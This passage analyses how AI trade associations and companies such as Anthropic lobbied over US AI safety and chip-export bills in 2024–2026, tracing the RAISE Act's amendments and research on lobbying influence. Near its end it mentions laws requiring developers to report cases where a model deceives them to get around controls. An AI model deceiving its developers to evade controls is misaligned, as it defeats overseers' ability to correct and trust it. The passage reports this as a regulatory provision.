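Supporters of safety rules have also appealed to competition with China. Abiri reports that Anthropic, which supported the chip bills, told the White House in 2025 that it backed the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. Some Democrats argue that well-designed safeguards will strengthen American leadership, and Abiri credits California's electric car rules with helping to create Tesla.

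The evidence that safety rules attract customers is at least as weak as the evidence that they drive companies away. One carmaker's success does not show that audits will make American AI more popular abroad. Supporters of the rules have a stronger argument that a lead gives developers time to test their models before rivals catch up. That benefit depends on developers using the time for testing, which many of the safety bills would require.

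## When do AI companies break with their associations?

Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 because ITI was trying to stop three chip-export bills that Anthropic supported. AI companies often disagree with their associations but rarely leave, and Anthropic had put up with similar disagreements before.

### Anthropic's departure from ITI

Six months earlier, ITI had defended Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company wanted the Pentagon to follow its terms of service. About 90 minutes later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ITI sent a letter of concern, which Reuters reported on 4 March. On 13 March it joined TechNet, SIIA and CCIA in asking a federal court to block the designation.

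The four associations feared that the government could blacklist any contractor after a contract dispute. In CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026), they wrote that they were not filing "to defend Anthropic's contract positions" or to judge any particular AI safety restriction. BSA signed a related letter to Trump, although its July member list does not include Anthropic. The associations were protecting an interest that all government contractors shared, so their support does not show what they would do when members' interests differ.

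Members' interests differed on chips. In a letter on 3 September, ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to remove the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act from the annual defence bill. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets. Supporters replied that the bills would make existing controls more durable and keep the best chips and chipmaking tools away from China's military and AI laboratories. Five days after the letter, Curi reported that Anthropic was ending its ITI membership.

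ITI confirmed that the bills were the reason. Its spokesperson added that "our membership is aligned" in believing that the bills "undermine the American tech stack". By then, this could be true only of the remaining members, and perhaps not all of them.

Curi quotes nobody from Anthropic, but the company had published its case for chip controls in 2025, when it supported the diffusion rule. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* argued that computing power was critical to America's lead, and that DeepSeek had made progress with chips it got before controls took effect. Anthropic also wanted more money for enforcement, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*. ITI wanted that too, so the two agreed on enforcement but disagreed about whether Congress should tighten the law.

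News of the departure came out six days before senators returned from their summer recess, while the defence bill was awaiting a vote. This made it harder for ITI to claim that it spoke for AI developers, which a quiet resignation after the vote would not have done.

Anthropic appears to have stayed in TechNet, since Curi reports a break only with ITI. Anthropic had joined TechNet on 6 June 2024, according to TechNet, and the two had since disagreed at least twice. TechNet signed the joint letter that SIIA published against the diffusion rule in December 2024. In September 2025, TechNet asked for changes to California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed that month. TechNet lobbies in all 50 states on many subjects, so it may have been more useful to Anthropic than ITI was.

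Anthropic is also in the Frontier Model Forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum in April 2026 to share information about Chinese competitors that copy American models by collecting their outputs. The Forum says it does not lobby, so its members can cooperate on this without agreeing about chip bills.

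### Where the companies and associations stood

Anthropic has also differed from other developers on open models. In July 2026, Microsoft and Meta signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The table lists that letter and three other measures alongside the four main safety bills. A blank means the sources in the last column give no position for that company, though it may have stated one elsewhere.

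| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Associations | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Cautiously for | Against | Against | | Against | CCIA, TechNet, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked for a veto | Axios, September 2024; veto letters, August and September 2024 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | | | Probably for | For | For | CCIA, TechNet and NetChoice for | Senate Commerce Committee, June 2025; Bloomberg Law, July 2025 |
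| SB 53 | For | | | | | CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | Anthropic's statement and the joint letter, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | | | | | | NetChoice against | Bloomberg Government, November 2025 |
| Ted Cruz's AI framework | | | | For | For | ITI, TechNet, NetChoice, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber for | Senate Commerce Committee, 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | | | | | | TechNet neither for nor against | TechNet's statement, 2026 |
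| Open-weight letter | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | | Axios, July 2026 |
| Three chip bills | For | | | | | ITI against | Curi, September 2026 |

Google's position on the moratorium is not certain, because the Senate Commerce Committee's list does not name the measure. But the list probably refers to the moratorium, since it includes the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, which both signed the U.S. Chamber's letter supporting the moratorium.

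The associations that fought SB 1047 accurately represented most of the leading developers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. The clearest splits in the table all involve Anthropic.

### Why members disagree

Chip companies earn money from foreign sales, while AI developers compete with foreign buyers for chips. Nvidia called the diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided", while Anthropic wanted it kept and better enforced. According to Mondaq, supporters of the GAIN AI Act similarly argued that American companies cannot use a chip sold abroad.

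This does not fully explain Anthropic's departure. OpenAI and Google also need enormous amounts of computing power, and Curi lists both as ITI members. Anthropic was also opposing one of its own investors, Nvidia.

Safety legislation affects an association's members differently. A company that already publishes a safety framework may even gain from a law requiring one, since its rivals can no longer drop theirs to save money. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists several international pledges that the company says it already follows, including the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

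All five companies in the table belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which looks for "a proven commitment to AI safety and security" in its members (Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*), yet three of them opposed SB 1047. Existing safety work makes a disclosure law like SB 53 easy to accept, but it does much less to make a company accept liability or a ban on releasing certain models.

An association can also more easily accept rules for frontier models when its members mostly build other products. When the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, BSA (2026) called it "credible and substantive" and a strong basis for further work. In July it asked senators to aim frontier safety rules at serious national security risks and to exempt less advanced models. Most BSA members sell business software and would have had few duties under the draft, but all of them might have benefited from its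 override of state laws.

Open-weight developers worry more than others about liability for misuse, because they cannot recall a published model. Nvidia also gains when more people run open models, because it sells the chips they need. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

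Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that the company had lobbied to ban open-weight models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models, yet they signed the July letter. A closed developer gives up very little by signing a general statement of support, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would lobby on a bill that restricted open models.

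A reputation for safety is also worth money, because a hospital or bank may pay more for a model it trusts. Developers seem to compete for that reputation. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the commitment the same day. Anthropic therefore had more to lose than most ITI members if customers noticed ITI lobbying against measures that Anthropic called vital to national security. But the reputation can also cost money. Anthropic lost government contracts in the Pentagon dispute, which arose from its insistence on its terms of service.

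### Do large developers want rules that hold back smaller rivals?

Critics say large AI developers support regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

The revenue thresholds count against the simplest version of this claim. Under the $500 million threshold in the three state frontier laws, Anthropic must comply with the main duties, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue does not. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* notes that the FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by developer size. Its strictest duties would fall only on the largest companies.

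The dispute over SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, also fits the theory badly. CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill and asked for a framework covering "all frontier models", which would have been harder on small companies than SB 53.

Critics have a better case about companies just above a threshold. A $2 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 100 times as large a share of its revenue as it would cost one with $50 billion. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit requirement would start at $50 million in revenue, and a $2 million audit would cost a company of that size 4% of its revenue. Such a company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year, so the audit would add only about 0.6% to its spending. The audit would be a real disadvantage against a larger rival, but it is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out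 of the market.

In an antitrust lawsuit from September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke the law by coordinating a slowdown. If the leading companies slow down together, their customers may get worse products, but smaller developers get more time to catch up.

The critics' theory fits the chip bills better, since they would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. But holding back Chinese AI is the bills' stated purpose, and most of the companies affected are not small start-ups. A company's commercial motive also doesn't determine whether a rule is good.

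### Political committees

Companies and investors that cannot persuade an association to share their view can spend money on elections instead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That sum would pay for about 11 years of TechNet's federal lobbying at its spring 2026 rate.

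Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates. CIO Insider's *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026) names OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz among Leading the Future's funders. Brockman's support does not establish OpenAI's position, although the company's leaders probably do not disagree strongly with him.

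Anthropic also set up a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, on 3 April. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), the committee gives to candidates from both parties and raises money from employees, who may each contribute up to $5,000 a year. To match the company's gift to Public First, 4,000 employees would have to contribute the maximum.

Leading the Future's budget was more than six times as large as Anthropic's gift, but the Democrats' midterm victories produced a Congress that looks less friendly to light regulation. Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, and the national result does not show how the candidates backed by each committee performed, so it does not establish that Public First's money worked.

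### What does a member's silence show?

A company that says nothing while its association opposes a bill may agree with the association, disagree but not care enough to say so, or prefer to let the association take the blame.

Outsiders can easily misread a company's silence. Microsoft's absence from what appears to be the Senate Commerce Committee's list of moratorium supporters could be taken as a sign of doubt, but Bloomberg Law described the freeze on state laws as a top priority for the company. Silence can just as easily be mistaken for agreement with an association. Anthropic belonged to TechNet when TechNet opposed the diffusion rule, but four months later Anthropic was publicly supporting the rule.

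A company's silence about its association's position is even weaker evidence of agreement when members do not control the association. Chamber of Progress says it keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree" (National Law Review), so readers cannot infer Google's or Amazon's view from its letters.

A company's silence is more informative when the company has a lot at stake and usually comments on similar bills. A bank that belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has little reason to discuss audits of frontier models. A frontier developer that has commented on other safety bills, but not on one that would require it to hire an auditor, has probably decided that silence serves it better. But it may be negotiating privately for changes rather than hoping the bill fails.

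Legislators can ask a company whether it supports a particular clause and whether it asked its association to oppose that clause. Voters and customers can judge a company's refusal to answer. Leaving an association is much stronger evidence of disagreement than anything a company says while it is a member, because a company that leaves also gives up the association's help on every other subject.

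## How much has the lobbying changed the law?

When legislators do what a trade association asked, the request is only one possible cause. Companies also lobby for themselves, and a governor may have already wanted the same change. Many bills also fail without any lobbying against them. About 88% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 did not become law, so an association that opposed 100 of them at random could expect about 88 to fail even if its lobbying had no effect.

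An association may also have more influence than it appears to. One that loses a vote may already have persuaded legislators to remove the provisions it disliked most, and one that stops a bill before anybody introduces it leaves no public record.

### What would count as evidence

Copied wording is the easiest evidence to check. If an amendment repeats a phrase from an association's letter, the drafter probably read the letter or used the same source. But the match doesn't show why legislators adopted the phrase. Legislators can also meet an objection in their own words, so lobbying may change a bill even when no wording matches.

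Officials can explain why they acted as they did, but a sponsor who made concessions may want to blame lobbyists, and a governor who listened to lobbyists will seldom admit it. Written records may also be unavailable. San Francisco Public Press asked for records of Scott Wiener's contacts with industry while he was revising SB 53. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials refused to release the documents, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

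Another method is to compare similar bills that faced different opposition. California dropped outside audits from SB 53, while Illinois kept them in SB 315. If the associations fought much harder in California, that would suggest their lobbying worked, but timing could also explain the difference. Illinois acted a year later, when models were more capable and two large states already had frontier laws.

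Refused requests matter as much as granted ones, because an association that asks for ten changes and gets three may have received only what legislators already wanted to give. This is a good reason to compare versions of a bill clause by clause, as Leahey recommends for federal rules in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. If two-thirds of proposed obligations change or disappear anyway, one deleted clause is weak evidence that a particular group caused the deletion.

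### The main cases

The last column of the table rates the evidence that trade associations, rather than the industry as a whole, made the difference.

| Case | What the associations asked | What happened | Other forces at work | Evidence for the associations' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Narrow the bill, then veto it | Legislators narrowed it and Newsom vetoed it | Opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and members of Congress; Newsom's own doubts | Strong for one amendment, weak for the veto |
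| California SB 53 | Narrow the bill; some wanted a veto | Legislators dropped audits and cut penalties, and Newsom signed it | Companies' own lobbying; the earlier veto | Moderate for the cuts, weak for any one association |
| New York RAISE Act | Remove audits, then veto the bill or copy California | Legislators removed audits, and Hochul had the bill rewritten on California's model | Investors, election spending, SB 53 as a ready-made text | Moderate |
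| Connecticut SB 5 | Change the definitions, then veto the bill | Lamont signed it | Lamont helped develop it; large majorities; local business lobbying | None for the veto requests, weak for earlier changes |
| 2025 moratorium | Stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99–1 | State attorneys general, Republican governors and Anthropic opposed it | Weak for putting it on the agenda; they lost the vote |
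| FRONTIER Act's state-law clause | Override state AI laws | The sponsors narrowed the clause, and Trahan then proposed a floor; no law by early December 2026 | A sponsor who already favoured preemption; objections from safety groups | Weak |
| GAIN AI Act | Drop it | Negotiators left it out of the defence bill | Nvidia's lobbying, with White House backing | Weak |

The clearest link between the lobbying and a change to a bill is in SB 1047. A committee quoted the associations' complaint about having to judge a model before training it, then removed the provision.

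Another AI company, Anthropic, helped defeat the associations on the moratorium. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium annoyed the White House, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the proposal in the New York Times.

The FRONTIER Act's state-law clause began with Jay Obernolte, who needed little persuading. He spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Each new version of the clause moved further from what the associations wanted.

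### How the RAISE Act changed

New York's RAISE Act is a good case to trace because its versions are public and reporters learned what the governor had asked for. But companies could influence the bill before its first public version. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, gave leading AI companies one draft in 2024 and another that December, and some responded with "very substantive engagement", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The published versions cannot show what changed as a result.

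| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
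| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of training costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

#### From introduction to passage

On 12 May, BSA, CCIA, NetChoice, SIIA and Chamber of Progress joined several other groups in R Street Institute's letter to legislative leaders, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to the bill's yearly audits, fines based on computing costs and headcount, liability for other people's misuse, and application to developers with no business ties to New York.

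Legislators amended the bill on 3 and 9 June, according to Open States, and the changes at least partly addressed all four objections. The March version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained the audits, the percentage fines and a whistleblower section with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee. The New York State Senate's June version contains none of these and covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

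The June version also narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse. A developer would be responsible for harm caused by someone else only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. The March version required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

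The new fines favoured the biggest developers. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have owed 5% of that, or $50 million, for a first violation under the March version, but only $10 million under the June version. The change lowered the potential fine for any developer that had spent more than $200 million.

The timing and the close match suggest that the letter, or the same objections made in private, had some effect. Bores had stressed audits and whistleblower protection in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The RAISE Act*, so he is unlikely to have dropped them because he thought them unimportant. But the versions of the bill don't show who asked for each deletion, and companies may have pressed for the same changes.

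The opposition continued after these concessions. The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to legislators on 10 June, and on 17 June CCIA and NetChoice asked Governor Hochul for a veto. CCIA (2025) complained that the bill would eliminate legal protections developers use to manage misuse by others. This probably refers to a clause in the March version that would have cancelled contracts shifting liability to customers. Legislators had already deleted that clause.

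NetChoice's Patrick Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, called standards such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" "perilously ambiguous". He also argued that requiring developers to describe how they reduce the risk of harm was compelled speech.

#### From passage to signature

Hochul refused to veto the bill but asked for a different law. A New York governor can send legislators proposed edits, known as a redline, and then negotiate with them, as Dayen explained in *The American Prospect*. On 9 December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

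Tech:NYC, an association for New York's technology companies, had publicly asked the state to match California. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that its president, Julie Samuels, argued this would create a national standard. Finger Lakes Public Radio's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists had also asked Hochul to drop the ban on releasing unsafe models.

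However, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC wanted. Unnamed sources said that, in talks with legislators, the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources are right, Tech:NYC influenced the general approach but did not dictate the text.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach, and that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Because he took part in the talks, he is a good source on who insisted on the change, but a weaker one on what persuaded Hochul. Blaming investors also makes his own concessions look better.

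Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NetChoice had made much the same complaint, and so had Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who found some definitions too broad or unclear, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. It is therefore unclear from her wording whose objection she accepted, if anyone's.

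The sponsors won back some of what Hochul had removed. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, not just how they approach them. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that a new state office will oversee AI developers. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to fund the office and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. CCIA and TechNet had opposed similar summaries and California's longer 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

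The final law, like the later FRONTIER Act, makes developers report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. This is an important exception to the rule described in some press accounts, that developers would have to report incidents only after someone had been harmed.

#### Other pressures on Hochul

Trade associations were only part of the campaign. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). In the week of the redline, the super PAC Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running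 for Congress.

Hochul was also raising money for re-election. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers for her. But supporters of the bill also raised about $250,000 for her, and her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws is a less likely cause of the redline because, although he had already announced the order, he didn't sign it until two days after the redline.

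The bill did not survive in its original form, even though San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in favour out of 79 sent to legislators. The number of letters on each side was a poor guide to influence in this case.

Industry pressure probably weakened the RAISE Act, but it is much less certain that the associations were the decisive part of that pressure. Their most important contribution may have been helping to weaken California's SB 53 earlier, which gave Hochul a milder law to copy that another Democratic governor had already signed.

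### What research on lobbying can show

Most of the relevant research concerns federal agencies, which publish their proposals, the comments they receive and the final rules. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence on those rules. According to Tran and colleagues, later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence.

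Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 suggests more caution. Love found that about two-thirds of citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to make their rules easier to defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

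A citation is therefore poor evidence that a comment influenced the rule. The remaining third does not prove influence either, because an agency may change a rule for other reasons and cite a comment that happens to support the change. Citations also do not show what companies told officials before the agency published its proposal.

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a commenter asked only for clearer language, but much less often when the commenter wanted a change of policy. A trade association could therefore have a high success rate while winning mostly small changes. Agencies also answered legal objections in detail but rarely changed their policies because of them, which is discouraging for trade associations because they rely heavily on legal arguments.

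Good evidence may help lobbyists more than political power does. Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency responded more to higher-quality comments, but it did not respond more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members.

These results do not transfer easily to legislatures. An agency must consider comments and keep its rule within a statute, whereas legislators can ignore every letter or delete a section without explaining why. Legislators also have to win elections, so donations and attack advertisements may affect them in ways that a study of agency rules would miss.

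*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) looks at AI more directly, drawing on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what officials discuss and which options they consider), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Interviews can uncover private contacts that no document records, but they cannot measure how often those contacts changed a law. The study also predates every case in the table except SB 1047.

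### Do the associations set the limits of debate?

If the experts are right about agenda-setting, an association can lose a vote and still influence which proposals legislators treat as realistic. Some of the record fits this view. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener's next bill did not try to ban the release of dangerous models, and Hochul removed such a ban from New York's bill. The moratorium lost 99 to 1, but a year later Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote a draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

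Both have other explanations. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had already rejected a stronger bill, and Trahan got audits and reporting duties in exchange for the limit on state laws. Legislators would have faced these constraints even if no association had written to them.

Others helped the associations set the standard of proof for regulating AI. Casper and colleagues describe a diverse group that wanted stronger evidence before governments acted, including Newsom, members of Congress, academics and an Andreessen Horowitz partner. Industry and academic views are not always separate, however. Casper and colleagues note that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not list.

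The events of 2026 suggest that associations do not control the limits of debate. Illinois required the yearly audits that California and New York had dropped. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a dangerous model, and senators discussed a duty of care much like the one in SB 1047. Bores said the final RAISE Act had already proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

The associations seem to have had more influence over these limits before AI's hacking abilities alarmed legislators and AI became an important election issue. A better test would compare the bills legislators introduce with the drafts they first share privately with companies, such as those Bores circulated in 2024. Without those drafts, outsiders can see which proposals failed but not which ones legislators dropped before making them public.
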